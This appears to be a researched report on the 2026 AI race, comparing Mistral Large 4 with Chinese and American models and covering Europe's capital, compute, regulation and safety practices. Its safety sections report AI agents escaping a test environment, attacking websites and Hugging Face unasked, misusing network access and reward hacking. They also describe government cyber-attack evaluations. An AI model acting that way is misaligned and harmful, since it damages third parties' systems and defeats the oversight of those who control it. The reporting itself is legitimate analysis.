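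Mistral presented its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on October 6. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses around 49 billion of them per token. Mistral trained it from scratch in two months in its own European data centers, using text in more than 160 languages, according to Qubit's *Megérkezett a Le Chonk, vagyis a Dagi, az EU legjobb AI-modellje* (2026). The company published the weights after about three more weeks of training, according to Punto Informatico's *Mistral Large 4*.

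### How far behind is Mistral Large 4?

The table compares Large 4 with leading Chinese open models on the Artificial Analysis index. The October scores, parameter counts and costs come from Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. The November scores, and the sizes of the two models without an October score, come from Artificial Analysis. The October and November scores are not comparable because the tests changed in between.

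| Model | Developer | Parameters, total / per token | October score | November score | Cost per test task, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | No figure | 46 | No figure |
| Hy4 | Tencent | 774 billion / 50 billion | No figure | 35 | No figure |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 552 billion / 16 billion | 39 | 33 (updated version) | $0.27 |
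| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 753 billion / 40 billion | 45 | 32 | $2.01 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | 1 trillion / 42 billion | 46 | 30 | $0.13 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral AI | 1.05 trillion / 49–52 billion | 38 (preview) | 26 | $1.13 |

Large 4 was the strongest model from outside the United States and China in October. In November it was 20 points behind the best Chinese model and 39 behind the American leader, Claude Fable 5.2. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro is about the same size as Large 4, scored higher in both months and cost about a ninth as much per task in October.

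Large 4 did best in cybersecurity. It scored 82 percent on CyberGym-E2E-AA, which Mistral says is the highest score of any model. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0 and 1 percent, but they declined some of the cybersecurity tasks, so their scores are a poor measure of their ability. On another cybersecurity test, DeepsecBench-AA, both American models beat Large 4, which scored 16 percent.

The French technology site Frandroid puts Mistral 8 to 10.5 months behind the American frontier, based on when American models reached similar scores. Mistral's Large 4 scores 85.0 on Frandroid's scale, a level Claude Opus 4.6 reached on February 5, 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Mistral AI*. GPT-5.2 came within about a point of that score in December 2025. Kimi K3 passed 85 points in mid-July, so Large 4 was at least two and a half months behind the Chinese leaders when Mistral presented it.

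Mistral Large 4 has probably narrowed the gap with China, although Frandroid and Epoch AI use different tests. In May 2025 Mistral Medium 3 scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, below the 139.3 that DeepSeek-R1 had scored in January. In April 2026 Mistral Medium 3.5 was nine months behind Alibaba on the same index.

Mistral will find it hard to keep up because it rarely releases large models. American closed models set nine new records on Frandroid's scale in 2026, while Mistral released one large model. Its next large model, Large 5, is reportedly in pre-training. Frandroid calculates that Large 5 would need to score about 100 points in March 2027, or 104 in June, to be only six months behind. Mistral gained 20 points in the 11 months between Large 3 and Large 4. At that rate, Large 5 would score only about 95 in March or 100 in June.

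### Other developers in continental Europe

Black Forest Labs, based in Freiburg and San Francisco, makes the FLUX image models. Adobe, Canva, Meta and Microsoft build on them, according to Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026). The company has raised more than $450 million, and investors valued it at $3.25 billion in December 2025. It had 90 staff in June 2026, according to Black Forest Labs' *Our co-founder and CEO urges G7 leaders to back open innovation* (2026), and 100 in October.

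Black Forest Labs (2026) says FLUX 3, which it introduced in July, learns from images, video and audio together and can learn to predict a robot's actions. A smaller open version from October can run on a home computer with 8 GB of video memory. The company is a leader in its field but does not compete with DeepSeek or Mistral in language and coding.

Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, was once Germany's hope for a rival to OpenAI. In late 2023 it announced a funding round of more than $500 million, but part of that was research, business and licensing commitments, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. In September 2024 it stopped trying to build ever larger language models and turned to software that lets customers use other companies' models. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, argued that a purely European language model was no longer a viable business.

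The Canadian developer Cohere agreed to buy Aleph Alpha in April 2026. Aleph Alpha's shareholders were to receive only about 10 percent of the combined company, according to CNA's *Canada's AI startup Cohere buys Germany's Aleph Alpha to expand in Europe*. The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, promised to invest $600 million. Soltys (2026) reports in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* that the companies settled terms in September, and that the merged business will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin.

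Public institutions also train models. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, data and training code. OpenEuroLLM, a group of about 20 universities, companies and computing centers, is developing open models for the EU's languages. Its budget of €37.4 million is about one-eightieth of what Mistral raised in September.

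Some well-known researchers have started laboratories in Europe and the UK. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta and founded AMI Labs in Paris. David Silver, who led the development of DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. Each laboratory reportedly raised about $1 billion in the first half of 2026. LeCun wants models that learn how the physical world works, and Silver wants systems that learn from their own experience instead of human text, so even if they succeed, they may add little to Europe's count of language models for some years.

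### Developers in the UK

Google DeepMind is the only laboratory in the UK that competes at the frontier. Its Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score on Epoch AI's index when it came out in November 2025. Google pays for the computing power and decides how to sell the models.

Stability AI, also in London, became famous in 2022 with the open image generator Stable Diffusion. Robin Rombach and colleagues had developed the underlying method in a German university laboratory. It works out a rough plan of an image before filling in the details, which takes much less computation than generating every pixel directly. Rombach left in early 2024, when Stability AI was in serious trouble, and persuaded about a dozen colleagues to join him at what became Black Forest Labs, according to CzechCrunch's *Ukryli se v temném lese a vybudovali AI startup s miliardovou cenovkou*. The UK thus lost most of the team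 behind its best-known independent model to Germany rather than the United States.

Most of the UK's newer AI companies specialize. Wayve, which raised $1.05 billion in 2024, trains models to drive cars, and Synthesia makes videos with AI-generated presenters. Such companies can succeed without appearing in any ranking of general-purpose models.

### Capital

European AI companies receive about 6 percent of the world's AI venture funding, according to Agenda Digitale's *Intelligenza artificiale, la via per la sovranità secondo l'AI Office*. The article summarizes a July 2026 report on the views of more than 100 experts the European Commission consulted. The experts thought the tightest financial limit was growth capital, the money that takes a company from research to industrial scale.

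A lack of capital does not explain why Mistral trails Z.ai and MiniMax. In 2025 ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, more than Z.ai and MiniMax raised together in their January 2026 listings. DeepSeek built R1 with its founder's money and no outside investors.

Private investment does not predict national output well either. The United States attracted 23 times as much private AI investment as China in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026), but produced only 1.7 times as many notable models.

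Europe and China differ most in how much their large companies spend from their own income. Alibaba and Tencent together spent about $18 billion on capital projects in the second quarter of 2026, five times what Mistral raised in its record round. Europe's large companies mostly make cars, machines, medicines and business software. Several have invested in Mistral or Aleph Alpha, but none trains a leading general-purpose model itself, whereas Xiaomi and Meituan have begun to do so in China.

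### Computing capacity

The EU has about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and 15 percent of its economic output. But training a competitive model takes only a small part of the EU's capacity. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips, which together can do nearly five times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as DeepSeek's.

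Training Large 4 took roughly 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming each chip was rated at 2,500 trillion operations a second and sustained 30 percent of that for two months. That is more than DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro, which Large 4 narrowly beat in October, and probably less than Moonshot AI used for Kimi K3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored higher than Large 4 but uses a third as many parameters per token. If DeepSeek trained Flash on as much text as V4-Pro, it used about a fifth of Large 4's training compute.

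Public computers in Europe are also large enough to train models that were recently among China's best. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast at arithmetic as one of DeepSeek's H800s. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, it could pre-train V3 in about three weeks, but many research groups share the machine. By the rule of thumb for training compute, the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus used about 1.6 times the computation that Epoch AI estimates for R1. Apertus is still much weaker than R1 at difficult mathematics and coding. Its developers did not give it the long reinforcement learning that taught R1 to reason.

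Europe therefore lacked experienced teams with steady access to chips for experiments as much as it lacked chips. Qubit reports that Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president for science, told Reuters the company trained Large 4 with a third to half of the computing capacity its Chinese competitors use. Distillation may also have saved Chinese developers time.

Unlike Chinese companies, Mistral can buy Nvidia's best chips, so more funding can ease its chip shortage. It borrowed $830 million in 2026 for a data center near Paris and committed €1.2 billion to another in Sweden. Mensch said the September funding would give Mistral computing power "very comparable to what the Chinese labs have", according to ITPro's *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round*. If Large 5 still trails Chinese models after that, a lack of chips will be a less convincing explanation for the gap.

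### Electricity prices

Industrial electricity in the EU cost more than twice as much as in the United States in 2025 and about 50 percent more than in China, but this adds little to the cost of training a model. If each of Mistral's 3,800 chips used 2 kilowatts including cooling, two months of training would take about 11 million kilowatt-hours. That power would cost $1.7 million at a European price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with $1.1 million at a Chinese price of 10 cents. Mistral's September funding round raised thousands of times the difference.

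The price matters more to a company choosing where to build a large data center. Running a one-gigawatt site all year would cost about $440 million more at the higher price, but that is only 5 percent of what the chips would earn if customers rented them at $2 an hour. Getting enough power may be a greater obstacle than its price, since the experts also found that Europe lacks energy capacity for new data centers, according to Key4biz's *AI di frontiera per l’Ue, nel rapporto anche 7 esperti italiani*.

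### A divided market

European finance ministers protect national control over capital markets, and energy ministers defend separate power grids, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI*. A pension fund in one country may struggle to invest in a startup in another, and startups expanding across Europe must deal with many legal systems and languages.

Some developers do not need a large home market. MiniMax earns most of its revenue abroad, and Moonshot AI and Z.ai also have many foreign customers. European startups can sell API access to the same customers. Language is a smaller barrier than it once was, since one model can serve customers who speak different languages.

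Division probably did more harm earlier, when it helped prevent Europe from developing its own large internet companies. WeChat, Taobao and Douyin grew within one country, protected from many foreign competitors, and now support their owners' chatbots. Most people in Europe search, shop and send messages through American services, so American companies have that advantage there.

Chinese cities compete to support AI companies, which has helped increase the number of companies, so having many governments is not in itself a handicap. But a startup in Hangzhou can sell throughout China without starting again in every province.

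### Foreign acquisition

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million. The sale has affected the UK's position more than any other event, because DeepMind's models would bring the country almost level with China in some rankings if they were counted as British. China's government now blocks comparable sales, as it did with Manus.

An independent DeepMind might not have built models as good as Gemini. Google gave it money and computing power for years before its research earned much, and few British investors in 2014 would have done the same. The sale moved ownership of the models out of the UK, but the laboratory and many of its researchers stayed in London.

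Foreign acquisitions do little to explain why continental Europe has produced fewer leading models. Aleph Alpha stopped trying to build leading models more than 18 months before Cohere agreed to buy it. Mistral has taken money from American and Korean investors but remains independent.

### Loss of researchers

Key4biz reports that Europe educates many of the world's AI researchers, but companies elsewhere develop most frontier models. China has also lost many researchers to the United States, and most of them have stayed there. It built a large industry anyway because it trains so many people and has domestic companies that want to hire them.

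Foreign laboratories in Europe also train people who later start companies. Mistral's founders came from DeepMind and Meta, and Silver from DeepMind. Emigration may become less important, because the number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, according to The Decoder. Europe's greater difficulty has been giving trained researchers a well-funded place to build large models.

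### What does the EU AI Act require, and has it held Europe back?

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Since August 2, 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models to:

- keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

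Developers of open models are exempt from most of the documentation duties. Stricter rules apply to models, open or closed, that could pose large-scale risks. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP could do so. Developers of these models must notify the Commission, test the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. Large 4 is probably above the threshold, based on its estimated training compute.

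The Commission's AI Office gained the power to supervise and fine these developers on August 2, 2026, according to Agenda Digitale's *Frontier AI in UE, la strada per la sovranità* (2026). Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. A 60-member scientific panel advises on enforcement, including which models to classify as posing large-scale risks, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*.

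Regulation cannot fully explain Europe's low output. The UK left the EU in 2020 and is outside the Act, yet Stanford HAI credited it with only one notable model in 2025. Europe was also behind before the Act's duties took effect, and Mistral presented its largest model two months after enforcement began. The Act also applies to American and Chinese developers that offer their models in the EU, Mistral's home market.

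China regulates public chatbots more closely in some respects, yet hundreds of services have completed the filing it requires before launch.

Other laws may have done more harm than the AI Act. The experts said that Europe's rules on training data, copyright and personal data remain unclear. A large American company can more easily afford lawyers to work through that uncertainty than a startup can. The UK has similar problems. It kept its version of the EU's data protection law, and its copyright exception for analyzing text covers only noncommercial research. These rules probably add delay and cost, but they do not explain why only one European company trained a trillion-parameter model.

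### What are European governments doing?

The EU supports two kinds of public computing site. AI factories are built around public supercomputers and offer startups and researchers computing time and advice. The planned gigafactories are much larger, with about 100,000 advanced chips each. In July 2026 the EU opened a call for gigafactories with up to €10 billion in public funding, according to the European AI Forum's *EAIF newsletter* (2026).

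If governments spent the whole €10 billion on chips at an illustrative price of €40,000 each, they could buy 250,000. Chinese data centers received eight times as many AI accelerators in the first half of 2026, though many were less powerful. The EU expects private investors to add to the public money. Gigafactories could give European laboratories the large, closely linked clusters that pre-training requires if operators reserve enough of each site for long training runs.

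The EU has also begun to invest directly in developers. The Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund helped lead Mistral's September round (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). Other programs mainly encourage companies and public bodies to use AI, with funding calls worth up to €1 billion (The Brussels Times, *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*).

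Some advisers want far more spending. In September 2026, a group including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager proposed spending €100 billion to triple Europe's share of world computing power to 15 percent by 2030. They hope this would attract another €1.5 trillion from private investors, according to Tech.eu's *Europe at "acute risk of marginalisation" unless billions in AI funding committed* (2026). Over four years, the public money would come to about $29 billion a year. Alibaba and Tencent were spending at a rate of $72 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026, so the plan depends almost entirely on private money.

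In January 2025, the UK set a target of increasing its public AI computing capacity 20-fold by 2030. The Isambard-AI supercomputer opened that year, and the government has promised up to £750 million for another in Edinburgh. It has also allotted up to £500 million to a Sovereign AI Unit, which supports British AI companies. That is enough to help several startups but not to fund a frontier developer. Mistral raised about five times as much in one funding round.

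### Does Europe need to train its own models?

Many European companies could do well by adapting an open model, even without a European frontier model. The software company Mozilla sees Europe's opportunity in the tools around models, such as those for security, legal compliance and putting models into daily use. A company that helps users put open models into production can earn money whichever developer is ahead. In Mozilla's survey, only 51 percent of open-model users had put one into production, compared with 63 percent of closed-model users, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026).

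This approach is also cheaper. The best open models are Chinese, and some cost much less to run than Mistral's Large 4. The German search company Ecosia announced in October that it would replace Mistral's models with Chinese ones, Punto Informatico reports, though Mistral's co-founder Guillaume Lample suggested that Ecosia might reconsider once Large 4 is finished.

The experts the Commission consulted also disagreed that Europe must build its own version of every technology. They thought it more important to have access to frontier models wherever they are made, a choice of suppliers and the ability to check how the systems work. But they doubted that less advanced models could fully replace frontier ones, which leaves Europe dependent on foreign developers for the most demanding work.

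Access to those models is not guaranteed, since the US government cut off foreign users of Anthropic's strongest models for a time in the summer of 2026. The next version of an open Chinese model may be closed, like Qwen4-Max, or subject to China's proposed export rules. A European company that had built its products on Qwen or Kimi could keep using its old copy, but competitors elsewhere could move to a better model. The company would also have to test for security flaws or political bias without seeing the training data.

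Mensch told reporters that Mistral keeps training its own models because customers want to know that they will get a better model in a year, and only a company that trains its own can promise that. Mistral still depends on Nvidia for chips, so the US government could limit its growth as it has limited China's.

Training a competitive open model costs far less than matching the American frontier. Mistral built Large 4 with a few thousand chips, and the model was only months behind the leading Chinese ones. European companies can use cheaper Chinese models for routine work and turn to a European developer if they lose access. But they will have that option only if enough of them, or their governments, buy from Mistral while its models cost more.

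## How does the race affect safety work?

Competition gives AI developers a reason to cut safety testing, because a company that delays a model for testing may lose users to one that does not. The evidence from China fits this argument but does not prove it. Chinese developers publish few safety results, and in government tests the safeguards on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber tasks. But Moonshot then deliberately made its next model worse at hacking. The most direct evidence comes from American companies, some of which cited competitors when they weakened promises to pause.

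### What evidence supports the race argument?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can turn AI development into a race to the bottom on safety. A developer that delays a release to run extra tests bears the whole cost of the delay, but everyone benefits if the tests prevent an accident.

Between July 2025 and July 2026, the leading Chinese developer on Epoch AI's index changed about every 40 days. A competitor could overtake a company that spent six weeks on extra tests, although some of those leads were too small for users to notice.

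Caution can help a competitor. *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026) reports that in June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 won praise in Silicon Valley while the Trump administration was still debating how to release Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 safely. However, Anthropic had not chosen that delay, and no published figures show how many customers it lost.

Changes in developers' safety promises are better evidence of the race's effect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some made their new promises depend on what competitors do. None of the three Chinese developers in the index has published a safety framework, so they have no comparable published pledges to weaken.

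A lack of money, as well as racing, may explain weak safety work in China. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* argues that funding is the main obstacle for independent researchers. China has 539 billionaires, but its charity rules make it hard for them to fund independent organizations. This limits outside scrutiny of the developers, though it does not explain why a company as rich as Alibaba publishes so little about safety.

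### The government tests of Kimi K3

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, 2026, a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. The table gives the main results.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench, a test of attacking known software flaws | 24% | 32% | No figure |
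| ExploitBench tasks with the most serious outcome | No figure | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps completed in a 32-step simulated network attack | 11 on average | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Full completions of that attack in 10 attempts | No figure | 1 | 6 and 7 |

Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, the best open model a month earlier. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. As in CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, the American models ran without some of the safeguards in their public versions. A member of the public might therefore have got more help with an attack from Kimi K3 than from a stronger American model.

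The results are preliminary. Because of how Moonshot's Kimi K3 was hosted, UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their usual tests, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no active defenders and did not penalize a model for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, poorly defended network by itself if someone gave it access and told it to.

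In August, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026). Ding and Anderson write that it did not try to break into other companies' websites, but that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported incidents in which their own models did. Poor control of AI agents is therefore a problem outside China too.

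The letter also raises doubts about how reliably the US government can keep testing Chinese models. CAISI lost two leaders between April and July, one after only four days. It has also reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

### How far behind are open models on cyber tasks?

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured two leading open models, both Chinese, against earlier closed models, all American. It put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

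The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from work a data analyst might manage to work that needs an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The upper figure of seven months comes from long simulated attacks, including the 32-step one that the testers later gave Kimi K3. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier even when it came out. So for long attacks, the range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI considers these results weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

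Open models may not soon match today's best closed ones, even though the lag has shortened. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. If open models stayed four to seven months behind, one would match them between August and November. In July, Kimi K3 was still far below the most capable American models.

Open models can also make attacks cheaper. At the developers' listed prices, a long test run cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

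### Why can't a developer recall released weights?

A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model. It loses these options once it publishes the weights. Anyone can then copy the weights and run the model in private, and users can often undo the training that taught it to refuse harmful requests. If someone later discovers a dangerous ability, the developer can publish a safer version but can't delete the old one from other people's computers.

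The time lag between closed and open models helps defenders. If the best closed models reach a new level of hacking ability several months before open ones, companies can use those closed models to find and repair weaknesses first. A shorter lag gives them less time to do this.

Open weights also help defenders, since an organization can use them to inspect its own software without sending it to an AI company. UK AISI uses them for some of its safety research. But Ding and Anderson report that in October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries.

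A developer that fears losing programmers to open competitors has a reason to release its model's weights before it fully understands the risks.

### Have Chinese developers held anything back?

Developers sometimes give up performance for safety. Moonshot AI removed cyber-related material from the training data and reinforcement-learning tasks for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October. The model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's own cyber test, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* in The Indian Express.

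Even the weakened model beat its predecessor on that test, so the release still made hacking ability more widely available. Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit is weak for a company behind the frontier, because it lets Moonshot publish almost any model less capable than the best closed ones.

Government pressure may have influenced Moonshot, which announced the model about a week after the Commerce Ministry proposed banning exports of some AI hacking tools. Moonshot must have started removing the data before the proposal, but officials had already discussed limits on foreign access with other developers in July.

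Other companies acted too. Tencent reduced the hacking ability of Hy4. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organizations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3. The companies took these steps during intense competition, so the race does not always prevent caution. But the steps all concern cyberattacks, the risk that most worried the government.

### What do Chinese developers publish?

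The main public documents are safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous, how the company will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. A system card reports a particular model's test results and safeguards.

SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31, or 3.6 percent, of the 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine models had results by launch day. No major Chinese developer had released a leading text model along with tests covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control.

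These figures cover only published tests, and the companies may have run others privately. The 857 releases, an average of 95 per company, probably include many minor versions that few developers anywhere would test separately. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major models.

Alex Colville of the think tank ASPI found in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese technical papers sometimes describe agents crashing internal systems or misusing network access they already had. None reported an agent breaking out of a properly secured test environment. In June, Alibaba's Qwen team concluded that prolonged training toward an imperfect goal inevitably leads to reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well on a task.

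The state also affects what companies disclose. Z.ai kept a public list of software weaknesses that GLM-5.3 had found, then removed it and said it would publish future findings through state databases. Chinese companies must report serious security incidents to the authorities but don't have to disclose them to the public. China's AI safety framework warns of models that deceive their testers or get around controls, but it sets no binding requirements based on a model's abilities.

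Chinese companies have also made joint safety commitments. They renewed and slightly expanded these in 2025, but DeepSeek did not take part in the second round, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. At that time, none of the Chinese companies that had signed international safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them, and compliance elsewhere was also patchy.

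Outside organizations do some of the testing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited companies to register for a new round of safety assessments in 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab has published a risk framework and test results that it produced with Concordia AI, a safety organization in Beijing.

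Concordia AI also runs a public monitor of models from 15 developers worldwide. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control, according to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but protection against loss of control had stagnated. In August, Concordia AI reported that the monitor's risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. A new version of the monitor was introduced in July, so a change in method may explain part of the rise.

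### How do European developers compare?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine AI companies. Google DeepMind did better than the Chinese companies, and Mistral came last.

| Domain | Google DeepMind | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | C (2.01) | D− (0.88) | D− (0.87) | F (0.47) | F (0.33) |
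| Risk assessment | C+ | F | F | F | F |
| Current harms | C | C− | C− | D− | F |
| Safety frameworks | C | D− | D− | F | F |
| Existential safety | D | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | C− | F | D− | F | F |
| Information sharing | B− | D | D | D− | D− |

Google DeepMind has published a safety framework, which it recently extended to cover manipulation, misaligned models and models used inside the company. But outsiders can't tell which internal body could stop a release over executives' objections. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek haven't published a framework, and the index recommends that Mistral publish a full one.

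Z.ai and Alibaba come closest to Google DeepMind on current harms, a domain that includes independent safety tests of their models. They are furthest behind it on risk assessment, which depends heavily on what a company publishes about its own tests. Part of the overall gap may therefore reflect secrecy rather than weaker safety, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell the two apart. Secrecy does not fully explain Mistral's position, since it also failed on current harms.

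Anthropic and OpenAI lead both the race and the index, so the grades do not show that the fiercest competitors are the least careful. Companies further behind may feel more pressure to cut corners, or may have fewer people to work on safety.

The index also left out Moonshot AI and used evidence only up to June 3, two months before the EU could fine companies such as Mistral under the AI Act. Its grades partly reflect companies' policy views, because companies get credit for supporting a 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

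### Would a larger American lead make it safe to slow down?

Amodei proposed in September 2026 that companies slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

The plan has three steps. First, companies give independent evaluators much the same access as employees, which Anthropic has promised to do even if other companies don't. Then companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

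China limits how far the second step can go. If American companies slow down for longer than their lead lasts, Chinese developers could overtake them. Suppose the lead is L months, Chinese developers keep their current pace and American ones slow to a fraction f of theirs. The Chinese developers catch up after

L / (1 − f) months

If American companies have a lead of six and a half months and slow to half speed, Chinese companies catch up in 13 months. The American companies make six and a half months' worth of progress in that time, so they gain six and a half months for safety work. The gain equals the original lead, however sharply they slow down.

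The best argument for widening the US lead over China is that it would give safety research more time. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of that research could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster, but the current lead would allow only about half a year. Amodei therefore supports stricter limits on chips, model theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic also argues that the countries that lead in AI can shape the rules for it.

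The calculation may be too pessimistic about the present lead, because it assumes that Chinese developers would not slow down if the leading American developers did. If Chinese developers learn from American models' answers, they would probably slow down too.

Qian doubts that any lead would seem large enough. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be, no one had a clear answer. Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible", a goal with no stopping point. Americans also keep finding new reasons to fear that China is about to catch up.

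Some people cite China's supposed advantage in data as a reason to get further ahead before regulating AI. Qian responds that Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of web content and that platforms such as WeChat keep outside crawlers out, so Chinese and American laboratories pre-train on largely the same text. She argues that if people treat every supposed advantage as a reason to wait, they can use China to block regulation indefinitely.

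Qian's criticism is strongest against people who would postpone any slowdown until the lead is larger. It applies less to Amodei, who treats the lead as a limit on how much to slow down and has promised to start with independent evaluators now. Wanting a safety margin is also reasonable, because estimates of the lag vary by several months and a stolen model could erase much of the lead overnight. But advocates of a larger lead could answer Qian by saying how large it must be before they would begin to slow down and how they would measure it.

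Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States already has a large enough lead over China to slow down, because it has about nine times as much AI computing power. If China spent half its computing power on research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left as China for running AI models. Slowing down might also cause little delay, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months.

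Parrack's argument gives a more stable measure than a lag in months. But it depends on export controls continuing to work, and on American companies being able to combine their computing power if China pools its own. It therefore supports both slowing down now and keeping the chip limits that Amodei wants.

Neither government has accepted the idea. President Trump opposed slowing down because he wanted to preserve the US lead over China, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). The state-run newspaper China Daily called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit" (Trivium China Podcast, *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*). Kendra Schaefer, who leads Trivium's research on technology policy, thinks Beijing takes AI risks seriously but rejects the idea that China's progress is the problem.

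The stricter limits on chips and distillation in Amodei's plan could give American companies more time, but they could also make China less willing to join the global agreement in its third step. China already describes efforts to ban distillation as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Independent evaluators may be the easiest part of the plan to start with, because a company can admit them without giving up its competitive position.
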